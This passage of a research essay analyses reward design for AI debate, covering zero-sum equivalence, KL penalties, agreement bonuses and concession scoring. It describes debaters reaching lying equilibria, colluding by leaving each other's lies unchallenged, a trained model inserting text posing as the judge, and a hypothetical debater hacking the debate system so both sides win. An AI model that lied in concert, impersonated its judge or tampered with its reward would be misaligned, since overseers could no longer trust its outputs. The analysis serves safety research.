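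The equilibria of a strategically zero-sum game are interchangeable but can have different payoffs. In the debate with honest arguments H1 and H2 and a lie, suppose each debater gets an extra 0.1 when its opponent uses H2. Each then gets 0 if both use H1 and 0.1 if both use H2. Both pairs are equilibria, and the zero-sum part of the payoff is 0 in each. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), Moulin and Vial also showed that such a game always has an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as any other. This follows from interchangeability, since each player can pick the optimal strategy that gives its opponent the highest payoff.

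Opponent-only terms can also make deals possible across a series of debates. Suppose that challenging the other side's argument gains a debater 0.1 at its opponent's expense, and that developers add 0.3 to a debater's reward when its own argument goes unchallenged. The rewards are:

| | Bob challenges | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice challenges | 0, 0 | 0.4, −0.1 |
| Alice stays silent | −0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |

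The bonus depends only on the opponent's choice, so in a single debate both debaters still challenge. But the game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, so if the debaters meet repeatedly and remember earlier debates, they can sustain mutual silence by each threatening to resume challenging if the other does.

Reward terms that depend only on the opponent's choice can matter when one player commits first. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* gives an example in which adding 8 to the first player's payoffs for one of the opponent's choices leaves the only equilibrium unchanged but raises what the first player can get by committing first from 3 to 9⅓. The honesty result for prover-estimator debate assumes that Alice commits first, so developers using that protocol can't assume that such terms are harmless.

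### How much the other terms can do

Many reward changes fail the exact test, including bonuses that both debaters earn for something they do together. To bound their effect, write Alice's reward as *u* + *e*₁ and Bob's as −*u* + *e*₂, where *u* is the payoff of a zero-sum game with value *v*. Suppose the highest and lowest values of *e*₁ differ by at most *r*₁, and those of *e*₂ by at most *r*₂. Let (*x*, *y*) be any equilibrium of the game with the extra terms.

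1. If Alice changes her strategy, her total reward can't rise. Her extra term can't fall by more than *r*₁, so *u* can't rise by more than *r*₁.
2. In the zero-sum game, Alice has a strategy that earns at least *v* against anything Bob does. Switching to it raises *u* by at most *r*₁, so *u*(*x*, *y*) is at least *v* − *r*₁.
3. Bob has a strategy that holds *u* to at most *v*. Switching to it lowers *u* by at most *r*₂, so *u*(*x*, *y*) is at most *v* + *r*₂.

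Every equilibrium therefore gives *u* between *v* − *r*₁ and *v* + *r*₂.

Now suppose the zero-sum part is symmetric and has an honest strategy with margin *g*. By changing strategy, Alice can raise *u* by at most *r*₁, and Bob can lower it by at most *r*₂. The earlier proof for approximate equilibria therefore applies, with *r*₁ and *r*₂ in place of Alice's and Bob's ε, and the probabilities that they lie satisfy

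ℓ<sub>A</sub> + ℓ<sub>B</sub> ≤ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/*g*.

With *g* = 0.5 and *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 0.1, the debaters' probabilities of lying add up to at most 0.4. If training also leaves each debater up to 0.05 short of its best response, the limit rises to (0.2 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. Once *r*₁ + *r*₂ reaches 2*g*, the limit is 2 and no longer rules anything out, because two probabilities can't add up to more than 2.

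This is a worst case, but some games reach it. Suppose that H1, H2 and H3 are honest arguments, and that these are the relevant parts of *u*:

| | Bob: H1 | Bob: H2 | Bob: H3 | Bob: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: H1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alice: H3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose H2 also beats the lie by 0.1. Alice gets a bonus of 0.1 for using H3, and Bob gets a bonus of 0.1 for using H2 or the lie. There is then an equilibrium in which Alice always uses H3, while Bob uses H2 60% of the time and lies 40% of the time. Alice gets 0.1 plus her 0.1 bonus, the same total she would get from using H1. Bob gets 0 from each of his options.

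In other games, the extra terms cause no lying, because they may favour honesty or honesty may have a stronger advantage. Suppose some honest strategy scores at least *g* more than any lie *whatever the opponent does*. A debater that replaces a lie with this strategy gains at least *g* in *u* and loses at most *r*₁ or *r*₂ in extra terms, so if both are below *g*, nobody lies at equilibrium. In the two-choice game based on OpenAI's MNIST results, an honest debater scored 0.78 more than a lying one against either choice, so the extra terms would have to vary by at least 0.78 before a debater could do as well by lying.

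### Removing harmless terms first

The limit can be much too pessimistic if the extra terms include harmless ones. Suppose *g* = 0.5 and each debater loses 0.1 of reward when it argues honestly, because honest arguments are longer. Treating these penalties as *e*₁ and *e*₂ gives *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.4. But each penalty depends only on a debater's own strategy, so we can make it part of the zero-sum game, with payoff *u* − *c*(*x*) + *c*(*y*) for Alice. Honest arguments still do as well against each other as before. The margin against lies falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but no extra terms remain, so neither debater lies at equilibrium.

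If the charge were 0.6 and no honest argument beat the lie by more than 0.5, lying would be the only optimal strategy, even though the game would still be equivalent to a zero-sum one. A developer who moves charges into the zero-sum part therefore has to measure the honest margin again.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) proves that every game splits uniquely into a part equivalent to a zero-sum game and a normalised part in which the players have identical payoffs. For a small two-player table, we can find the identical-payoff part by subtracting each row's average and each column's average from the total reward, adding back the overall average, and giving each player half of what is left. These halves are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the rest of the game passes the exact test with γ = 1.

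For a real debate, the table is too large to average, so developers have to identify harmless terms from the reward formula. If they can't, they can take *u* to be half the difference between the two rewards. Then *e*₁ and *e*₂ are each half the total reward, and *r*₁ + *r*₂ is the range of the total. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses the same split and solves the zero-sum game. If both players use that solution in the original game, neither can gain more than half the range of the total by changing strategy.

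### Opposed rewards, different beliefs

Even if the rewards always add up to zero, the debaters may behave as if they didn't, because they disagree about what the judge will do. Suppose each has an even chance of winning if they stay on the current topic, but either could move the debate to a technical point about statistics. Alice thinks the move would give her a 70% chance of winning, while Bob thinks it would give her only 40%. With rewards from −1 to 1, Alice expects 0.4 from the move and Bob expects 0.2, so neither has a reason to object. If the judge is easily confused by statistics, neither debater will try to prevent this.

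Economists know this situation as a bet between people who disagree. According to *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Morris, Samet and Feinberg independently proved that players can find a bet from which each expects to gain if and only if their beliefs can't come from a common prior. Beliefs come from a common prior when the players start with the same probabilities and update them on different information.

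The tolerance bound applies here too. Let *u* be the payoff as Alice estimates it, and suppose the debaters' estimates of her chance of winning differ by at most δ. Bob's expected payoff is then −*u* plus a term between −2δ and 2δ, so *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₂ is at most 4δ. If the estimates differ by at most five percentage points, *r*₂ is at most 0.2. If the honest margin is 0.5 by Alice's estimates, the debaters' probabilities of lying then add up to at most 0.4, the same limit as in the earlier example.

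Two copies of the same model should mostly agree about how the judge will respond. A drawback of training debaters separately is that they might not agree. Training should correct disagreements about common situations, because the real rewards are opposed, so at least one debater will do worse than it expected. Training helps less when a debater makes a move that neither has seen the judge respond to.

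## What does a KL penalty do to a zero-sum debate?

A KL penalty reduces a debater's reward when it says things that a reference model would rarely say. If each debater makes a single statement and both speak at once, the penalised game is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, and it has exactly one equilibrium. In a debate with several turns, one debater's choices affect the other's penalty, so the equivalence usually fails. Adding the size of each debater's penalty to the other's reward restores the equivalence.

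### The size of the penalty

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. Suppose Bob raises a certain objection half the time, while the reference model would raise it 1% of the time. The *log-ratio* of that objection is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio over everything a debater might say. If Alice says *a* with probability *x*(*a*) and the reference model says it with probability *m*(*a*), then

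KL(*x*) = Σ *x*(*a*) ln(*x*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)), summed over every *a*.

The divergence is measured in *nats* and is 0 if Alice behaves exactly like the reference model, however long her statements are. If she always says something that the reference model would say one time in 400, the divergence is about 6 nats. Training multiplies the divergence by the weight β and subtracts the result from her reward, so at β = 0.05 she loses about 0.3.

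Developers use the penalty mainly because they don't trust the reward on unfamiliar text. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that a learned model of human preferences is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers may want to keep the model they are training close to one they already know is safe.

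A debate judge can have the same weakness. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without an opponent, it learned to insert passages in which it posed as the judge or as Bob. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. If a reference model would write such a passage once in 10,000 solutions, always writing one adds 9.2 nats to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.46 at β = 0.05. But the penalty is just as large for a correct objection that the reference model would make equally rarely.

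Kenton and colleagues don't mention using a KL penalty in their own training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used one earlier, at least implicitly, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, because they trained with a form of direct preference optimisation, which has a KL penalty built in.

### One simultaneous move

Suppose Alice and Bob each make one statement without seeing the other's. Alice's reward is *u*(*x*, *y*) − βKL(*x*), and Bob's is −*u*(*x*, *y*) − βKL(*y*). The total is −βKL(*x*) − βKL(*y*), and each term depends on only one player's strategy, so the game passes the earlier test for strategic equivalence. It still passes if both debaters pay the sum of the two penalties, because neither can change the other's share. Either way, the equivalent zero-sum game pays Alice

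*u*(*x*, *y*) − βKL(*x*) + βKL(*y*).

This game has only one equilibrium. Suppose Alice had two different equilibrium strategies. By interchangeability, both would be best responses to the same strategy of Bob's. If she mixed them equally, her average score from the judge would be the average of the two strategies' scores, but her penalty would be less than the average of their penalties, because KL is strictly convex. The mixture would beat both, so neither could have been a best response. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also derives uniqueness from strict convexity and identifies the equilibrium as a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

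The best response has a simple formula, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, use to explain how the penalty restrains a player. Alice says *a* with probability proportional to

*m*(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*, *y*)/β).

Under a KL penalty, a debater starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of statements that score well. A statement that has almost no probability under the reference model may remain rare even if it would win the debate.

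In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers could use this kind of reweighting to estimate what training would do. They would sample many debates from the original model and give more weight to those that score well. The paper cautions that samples won't reveal arguments the original model almost never makes, even though reinforcement learning can still discover them through gradual changes.

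### A unique equilibrium can be dishonest

Suppose honesty beats lying by *g* = 0.5, and two debaters who make the same choice draw. Honesty then scores 0.5 more than lying whatever the opponent does. If the reference model lies 90% of the time, its odds of honesty are 1 to 9, and the formula gives equilibrium odds of

(1/9) × exp(*g*/β).

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces how often each debater is honest from about 94% of the time to about 23%, even though the equilibrium is unique and the judge favours the truth. Each debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest at a β of about 0.23.

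The equilibrium strategy may also do badly in the original game. At β = 0.5, Alice lies 77% of the time, so an opponent who is always honest and has no KL penalty beats her by 0.38 on average. Her guarantee covers only the penalised payoff, which includes a bonus for Bob's distance from the reference model, even though this bonus doesn't help her persuade a judge.

### Several turns

In a longer debate, Bob's expected penalty depends on which positions he has to respond to. It is a sum over positions, and each term is the product of the probability that Alice's choices allow the position, the probability that Bob's own earlier choices do, and the divergence of his next statement from the reference model's. Because each term multiplies a probability set by Alice's choices by one set by Bob's, we can't generally split the total penalty into a part that depends only on Alice's choices and a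 part that depends only on Bob's.

For example, suppose Alice can open with an everyday topic or a technical one. Bob can always reply as the reference model would, with no penalty, or plan to give a precise reply whenever the topic is technical. The precise reply adds 4 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.2 at β = 0.05. This example ignores the penalty on Alice's opening, which depends only on her strategy.

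| | Bob replies as usual | Bob plans a precise reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alice opens with everyday topic | 0 | 0 |
| Alice opens with technical topic | 0 | −0.2 |

The table shows the debaters' total reward. If the penalties separated, the two diagonals would have the same sum, but one adds up to −0.2 and the other to 0. The game therefore fails the test with γ = 1, and in general no other γ works either.

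Now suppose the code computes one penalty for the whole transcript and subtracts it from both rewards. This is harmless when the debaters each move once, simultaneously, but over several turns Bob can reduce the penalty on Alice's words by not provoking unusual ones. Both debaters want an exchange to which the reference model assigns high probability, so they have a common interest alongside their opposed ones.

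### What a challenge costs

Suppose Alice has told a lie that the reference model would nearly always leave unchallenged. If Bob challenges it, he gains 0.5 from the judge and Alice loses 0.5. But Bob has to make an unusual objection and Alice an unusual defence, each of which adds 6 nats to its author's KL term. At β = 0.05, this increases each debater's penalty by 0.3.

| Penalty rule | Bob's net gain from challenging | How often he challenges |
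|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own penalty | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 98% |
| Each pays both penalties | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 12% |
| Each pays its own and receives the other's | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.5 | over 99.9% |

The last column uses the best-response formula, which gives odds of about exp(net gain/β) in favour of challenging. If Bob's KL penalty covers only his own words, he usually exposes the lie. If it also covers Alice's defence, he does better by staying silent, even though the judge would have sided with him.

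A developer watching the judge's scores might not notice the problem, because a debate with an unchallenged lie looks ordinary. The KL penalty would also be low, which could make training appear to be going well.

### Crediting the opponent's penalty

The last row of the table shows the standard repair. Alice receives

*u* − β × (her log-ratios) + β × (Bob's log-ratios),

added up over all turns, and Bob receives the negative of this. The two rewards add up to zero in every debate, however much one player's choices affect the other's penalty.

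In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) use this reward for games such as poker, in which players take turns and hide some information from each other. Each turn, the reward subtracts a penalty for the log-ratio of the move from the mover's payoff and adds the same amount to the opponent's. They prove that the resulting game has a unique equilibrium.

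Munos and colleagues use the same reward for language models. Two models answer a prompt, and each model's reward is the probability that a person would prefer its answer, minus its own KL penalty, plus the other model's penalty. The game is constant-sum, and they prove that it has a unique equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same formulation.

The training algorithm of Munos and colleagues, however, penalizes each model for its own log-ratio without adding the other model's penalty to its reward. This omission makes no difference in their setting, because each model gives only one answer and can't affect the other's penalty. If a developer reused this part of the code for a debate with several turns, the game would generally stop being equivalent to a zero-sum one.

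Chen and colleagues include the credit at every step of a longer game and work backwards from the last step, finding the unique equilibrium at each one. They also show that the penalty makes it easier to learn an equilibrium from a fixed record of past games. With *n* games, their error shrinks roughly like 1/*n*, compared with the usual 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as much data reduces it about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. This error is what players could still gain in the *penalised* game, so a small error doesn't mean that they are close to optimal in the original one. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) obtain the same rate with a related method in *Beyond Pessimism*.

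The credit also gives each debater an incentive to raise the other's KL divergence. Suppose Bob can ask a question that adds 1 nat to his own divergence but forces Alice to add 6 to hers when she answers. At β = 0.05 he gains 0.25, even if the judge ignores the exchange. This could hurt an honest debater whose answer needs an unusual explanation, so developers have to measure the honest margin with the credits included.

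Perolat and colleagues give another fix that doesn't use the credit. It divides Bob's penalty at each position by the probability that the other player's choices, and any chance events, lead there. If Alice raises a technical topic a quarter of the time, Bob's penalty is four times as large when she does. His average penalty is then the same as if she always raised it, so it depends only on his own strategy. They note that the credit is better suited to learning from samples because it doesn't involve this division. Dividing would be especially impractical in a language debate, where the probability of Alice's exact words is usually tiny and the penalties would be enormous.

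### What remains true without the credit

Without the credit, a debate still has a unique equilibrium if it is finite, the debaters take turns and see everything said so far, and the reference model gives every possible move some probability. The last player to move has exactly one best response, because the penalty is strictly convex. That response determines both players' expected payoffs from that position, so the player who moves just before also has exactly one best response, and so on back to the start.

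The best-response formula gives every move a positive probability, so every position can occur. Therefore, no equilibrium can depend on a threat that the players never have to carry out. This argument works whether each debater's payoff includes only its own penalty or both penalties.

If each debater bears only its own KL penalty, the debaters lose their payoff guarantee against any opponent. Suppose Alice gains 0.1 from an unchallenged lie, and a challenge would transfer 0.2 from her to Bob and penalize each of them by 0.3. Bob then loses 0.1 by challenging, so he challenges only about 12% of the time, and Alice does better on average by lying. But if she later meets a Bob from another run who has no penalty, he always challenges, and her lie leaves her 0.4 worse off than honesty would. If each debater were also credited with the other's penalty, the original Bob would have challenged about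 98% of the time, and Alice would have had a reason not to lie.

We can still limit how much the debaters lie if each pays only its own penalty. Take a symmetric debate with free answers and an honest strategy *h* with margin *g*, and suppose *h* never costs more than *K* nats on average, whatever the opponent does. Switching to *h* raises a debater's penalty by at most β*K*, so at equilibrium it can't improve the debater's score from the judge by more than that. The earlier proof for approximate equilibria then gives

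ℓ<sub>A</sub> + ℓ<sub>B</sub> ≤ 2β*K*/*g*.

With *g* = 0.5, *K* = 6 and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.005, the two debaters' probabilities of lying can add up to at most 0.12. If β is 0.05, the limit rises to 1.2, which allows one debater to lie all the time.

There can be more than one equilibrium if the debaters choose their answers simultaneously before arguing. Suppose the reference model answers falsely 90% of the time, and a true answer beats a false one by 0.5. If the answers differ, the argument adds 6 nats to each debater's KL divergence from the reference model, and if they agree it adds none. At β = 0.05, with both penalties subtracted from each debater's payoff, the debaters almost always tell the truth in one equilibrium, but each does so only 3% of the time in another. In the dishonest equilibrium, a debater that tells the truth usually starts an argument whose combined penalties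 are larger than its gain from winning. If only its own penalty were subtracted from each debater's payoff, the dishonest equilibrium would disappear.

The uniqueness argument also does not apply to debaters that reason privately before they speak, like those of Kenton and colleagues, because neither debater sees everything the other has written.

### Returning to the original game

The KL penalty shifts the equilibrium but also helps training converge. Perolat and colleagues prove that without the penalty, strategies keep cycling under a standard learning method in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every move. With it, the strategies themselves converge.

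Developers can reduce the shift by gradually lowering β, or by repeatedly solving the penalised game and using each solution as the next reference. Perolat and colleagues prove that resetting the reference this way leads to an equilibrium of the original game if all its equilibria use every move. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, they got their best result by lowering β from 1 to 0.05. The two players could then gain a total of 0.10 by switching to best responses, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method. Training sometimes diverged when β was low.

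These guarantees may not carry over directly to language models. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) says that they apply when the method represents a strategy as a plan for the whole game, but a language model chooses probabilities one step at a time. It adds that step-by-step versions of the method have still played very well in large games such as Stratego.

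If the original game has many equilibria, the reference model affects which one training reaches. In the earlier example with honest arguments H1 and H2 and a lie, every mixture of H1 and H2 is optimal. Suppose the reference model uses H1 three times as often as H2. As β shrinks, lying disappears and the honest arguments score almost equally, so the debaters also end up using H1 three times as often as H2.

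*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this in small games whose equilibria are all known. When the reference started at the desired equilibrium and was updated during training, the players reached that equilibrium with an average error of 0.007 in a probability such as how often to bluff. In one game, though, training missed targets near the edge of the range, reaching 0.186 when the target was 0.32. When the reference wasn't an equilibrium and stayed fixed, the players could still gain a total of 0.08 to 0.25 by switching to best responses.

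A developer could use this to favour H1, which scores better than H2 against liars. But moving the reference weakens the original reason for having one. If each new reference is the latest debater, small permitted changes can add up, and the debaters may write text that the judge can't assess reliably.

### One network in both roles

Developers often use the same network, with weights θ, for both debaters and assign the role in the prompt. Alice's expected score is *u*(θ, θ) and Bob's is −*u*(θ, θ), so their sum is 0 for every θ and its gradient is zero. Training on the sum would therefore leave the weights unchanged. Subtracting each role's KL penalty from its score leaves only the penalties in the sum, and maximising it would pull the network back towards the reference model.

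Training therefore has to update each role while holding the other fixed. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single network that plays both sides of simple language games. It uses each player's reward to change the probabilities of that player's words. The updates don't automatically cancel, because they apply to different words.

Liu and colleagues also subtract each role's average reward from the rewards in that role. Suppose Alice wins 70% of the time, making her average reward 0.4 and Bob's −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for Alice and 1.4 for Bob, and a loss counts as −1.4 for Alice and −0.6 for Bob. Without this correction, training would tend to discourage Bob's words because his role is harder. In their experiments, models trained without it stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps. Wells and colleagues likewise compared debates separately for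 each role.

In a symmetric debate, both updates push the weights in the same direction on average, because what helps one debater also helps the other when they swap roles. With fixed sides, the updates may conflict. If a more forceful style helps the critic but hurts the defender, and the network can't fully adapt its style to its role, the two updates can cancel even though each debater could still improve on its own. Training would then stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium between separate debaters.

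Kenton and colleagues warn that training both roles in one network may cause them to interfere with each other's learning, but separate networks would have doubled the memory for the weights. They reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable. For each training example, their method picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to the end. It then updates the network using only the sampled turn and treats the earlier turns as fixed.

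Adding a zero-sum KL penalty to this method would require counting penalties on turns after the sampled one. Alice's opening affects what both debaters say later, so its reward would need to subtract the KL penalties on her later turns and add those on Bob's, even though the update changes only the opening.

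## What happens when both debaters can gain, or both can lose?

If a reward lets both debaters gain together, they may do so by telling the same lie, and if it lets both lose together, each may avoid the loss by not pointing out the other's mistakes. This is usually called *collusion*, but it doesn't require planning. It can arise whenever neither debater would do better by exposing the other.

Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, and this reasonable worry motivates the idea of a shared reward. But without a prior definition of honesty, a judge can only reward what it can see, such as whether the two answers agree.

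### A bonus for agreeing

Suppose honesty beats lying by *g* = 0.5, there is only one plausible lie, and each debater gets a bonus *b* when the answers match. The payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

| | Bob honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honest | *b*, *b* | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Alice lies | −0.5, 0.5 | *b*, *b* |

If both debaters lie, each gets *b*, and one that switches to the truth gets 0.5 instead. Mutual lying is therefore an equilibrium when *b* is at least 0.5. If *b* is lower, a debater gets more by being honest whatever the opponent does, which agrees with the earlier tolerance bound.

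At *b* = 0.6 there are three equilibria. In one both debaters are honest, and in another both lie; each debater gets 0.6 in either case. In the third, each tells the truth one time in twelve and gets about 0.51. These equilibria aren't interchangeable, because combining Alice's strategy from the honest one with Bob's from the lying one doesn't give an equilibrium. She gets 0.5 and he gets −0.5, and either could get 0.6 by switching to the other's answer. The earlier proof that nobody lies at equilibrium therefore no longer works, even though an honest debater still gets 0.5 against a liar.

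The equilibrium that training reaches depends on where it starts. At *b* = 0.6, lying is better only against an opponent that tells the truth less than one time in twelve. This can happen because the debaters are often copies of one model, and a model with a misconception gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. If it gives the right answer 5% of the time, a debater earns 0.505 on average by being honest and 0.545 by lying, so training reinforces the misconception. Without the bonus, it would earn 0.475 by being honest and −0.025 by lying.

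The margin also varies between questions. A bonus of 0.1 is harmless where *g* is 0.5, but it makes mutual lying an equilibrium on the questions where lies are hardest to refute, those with a *g* of 0.1 or less.

### A small stake in the right answer

The debaters might instead care, at least a little, about whether the person they advise reaches the right answer. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies two such debaters, who both know the true answer. The first states an answer, and the second hears it before stating its own. If the answers match, the person accepts that answer and picks one of the debaters at random. If they differ, both debaters present evidence and the person picks the more convincing side. A debater gets 1 for being picked, plus a small amount ε if the person's final answer is right.

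Now suppose the truth is harder to argue for, so that the false answer wins whenever the two meet. The second debater's payoffs are:

| | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First told the truth | 0.5 + ε | 1 |
| First lied | 0 | 0.5 |

As long as ε is below 0.5, the second debater lies in both cases. The first debater would get 0 by telling the truth, so it lies too. Each gets 0.5, but would have gotten 0.5 + ε if both had told the truth.

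The debaters' common interest in the truth is too weak to matter in this game, because agreeing on the truth means giving up half a win. When two debaters have only a small common interest, whether in the truth or in the wrong answer, the outcome depends on which answer wins the argument. Sornwanee also proves that if the truth is easier to argue for, two debaters who slightly prefer the person to be wrong will both tell the truth.

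On questions with known answers, developers can reward honesty directly. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic, Bob, on a fixed set of Alice's solutions and rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for him to learn from. Training a debater to be honest can therefore be difficult even when developers can define honesty.

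### Penalising both for a confusing debate

Developers might also want to punish both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. Vojtěch Kovařík argued against this in 2020 with an example that *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes in full. A debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it makes both debaters lose.

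To check this, suppose Alice starts from even odds, a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the judge's confusion is equally likely whether she would have won or lost. If she raises the flaw, the judge avoids confusion in 90% of debates and she wins 55% of those, or 49.5% of all debates.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She raises the flaw, and confusion is a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 |
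| She raises the flaw, and both lose if the judge is confused | 0.495 | 0.405 |

With draws, the objection is worth raising if it improves Alice's chances at all. With the joint penalty, it has to improve her chances by more than 5.6 percentage points if the risk of confusion is 10%, and by more than 12.5 points if the risk is 20%. The result depends on which debates become confusing. If Alice would have lost all of them anyway, her chance of winning would still be 55%, and she would raise the objection under either rule.

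The penalty is tempting because draws give a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge. A debater with only a 10% chance of winning can raise its expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.5 by doing so. The judge could instead decide who caused the confusion and move some reward from that debater to the other. This keeps the rewards opposed, but it works only if the judge can tell who was responsible. Draws may not help training much anyway. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without an opponent.

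Kovařík concluded that any departure from fully opposed rewards will probably make debaters weigh exposing flaws against protecting their combined reward. This is slightly too broad, since a penalty that depends only on a debater's own strategy leaves the equilibria interchangeable. But it does apply to penalties that one debater can trigger for both.

### Paying debaters to concede

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski reached the opposite conclusion from Kovařík and proposed a debate that is deliberately not zero-sum. One side makes a proposal, and then the two take turns arguing. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument seems to defeat the previous one. If it does, the speaker gets 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater that concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn. The debate ends at random or when neither side has more to say.

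In his example, someone finds $100 and the first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each has won 1 point and lost 2, so both finish with −1.

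Demski wanted debaters to concede when they had no honest reply left. If debaters lost only 1 point for a defeat, the scoring would be zero-sum, but they would have little to lose by telling a convincing lie: the liar gains 1 point and loses it again if the opponent refutes the lie. If the debate ends before the refutation with probability *p*, the liar gains *p* points on average. With a 2-point penalty for a defeat, the average is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative if *p* is below one half.

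The worry about concessions was realistic. When Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters opposed rewards and told Bob to confirm correct solutions, he conceded often early in training but rarely by the end. By then he behaved as he did in runs where they had told him to make the strongest case against Alice.

But a rule that discourages false objections can discourage true ones as well. Suppose a debater has an objection that will convince the judge, and the opponent has a probability *q* of finding a reply that convinces the judge in turn. Counting only these two turns, the objection earns:

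| Chance that the reply succeeds (*q*) | Defeat costs 1 | Defeat costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Conceding earns 0. With the zero-sum score, objecting is always at least as good as conceding, whether or not the objection is true. With Demski's score, objecting is better only when *q*, the chance that the opponent overturns the objection, is below one half. His rule therefore works as he intended if opponents can overturn fewer than half of the true objections and more than half of the false ones. If a liar can overturn a true objection 80% of the time, the honest debater will concede to the lie.

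Demski acknowledged that the game may have many equilibria. If every argument has a reply that can fool the judge, honesty is still an equilibrium, because an honest opponent concedes to a true objection. But the game then resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either debater can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and both may prefer to stop immediately. Honest debaters also stop immediately, so a developer can't tell the good equilibrium from a bad one by how soon the debaters concede. Short debates also give debaters little practice at refuting lies.

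Rescaling the debaters' points cannot make this game zero-sum. If we double Alice's points, the two debaters' points add up to zero for each of her successful objections, but to −3 for each of Bob's.

Rohin Shah, later one of Kenton's co-authors, questioned the proposal in an exchange under the essay. He pointed out that the first debater could lie and the second would concede for fear of losing 2 points, which he thought was a worse outcome than under zero-sum scoring. He also argued that zero-sum scoring already has an honest equilibrium if liars eventually run out of convincing replies, because the honest side then wins. If liars never run out, the debaters face the same game whether they are honest or not, so no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium.

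Demski replied that a losing debater could keep producing replies until the result depended on who happened to speak last. An even chance of winning is better than certain defeat, so zero-sum scoring gives the debater a reason to carry on. This incentive is real, but it requires an endless supply of convincing false replies, which would make the judge's verdict unreliable under any scoring rule. Demski came to agree and added a note to the essay conceding that it gives little reason to prefer scoring that isn't zero-sum. He still preferred to assume that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find during training than honest replies. He accepted, though, that dishonest debaters should then tend to fail anyway, so the extra penalty would seldom be useful.

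### Can training produce collusion?

Another commenter raised the standard objection that such scoring encourages collusion. Demski answered that this objection treats training too much like a negotiation between people. He argued that if training rewards each statement only for its immediate result, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma will learn to betray each other. He acknowledged that other training methods might lead to different behavior, and that a model might develop its own goals and collude to pursue them.

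His answer covers deals that depend on later retaliation. It doesn't cover the agreement bonus, where two liars are in equilibrium within a single debate. A debater that cares only about its immediate reward has no reason to switch to telling the truth, which would lower its reward from 0.6 to 0.5.

Debaters with opposed rewards might still collude by interfering with the reward itself. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that hacks the system running the debate so that both sides win forever. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, which is a good incentive if it cares only about that debate. If it also cares about later ones, it may prefer to let the hack succeed. Both debaters could then gain, even though the formula for their rewards is zero-sum.

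### Debaters told to collaborate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, make a more recent case for debates that aren't zero-sum. They asked pairs of language models to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses and compared three kinds of debate. In competitive debates, each model had to defend an assigned side before a judge. In consensus-seeking debates, the models tried to agree. In collaborative debates, each model was supposed to add evidence the other had missed and accept the other's correct points.

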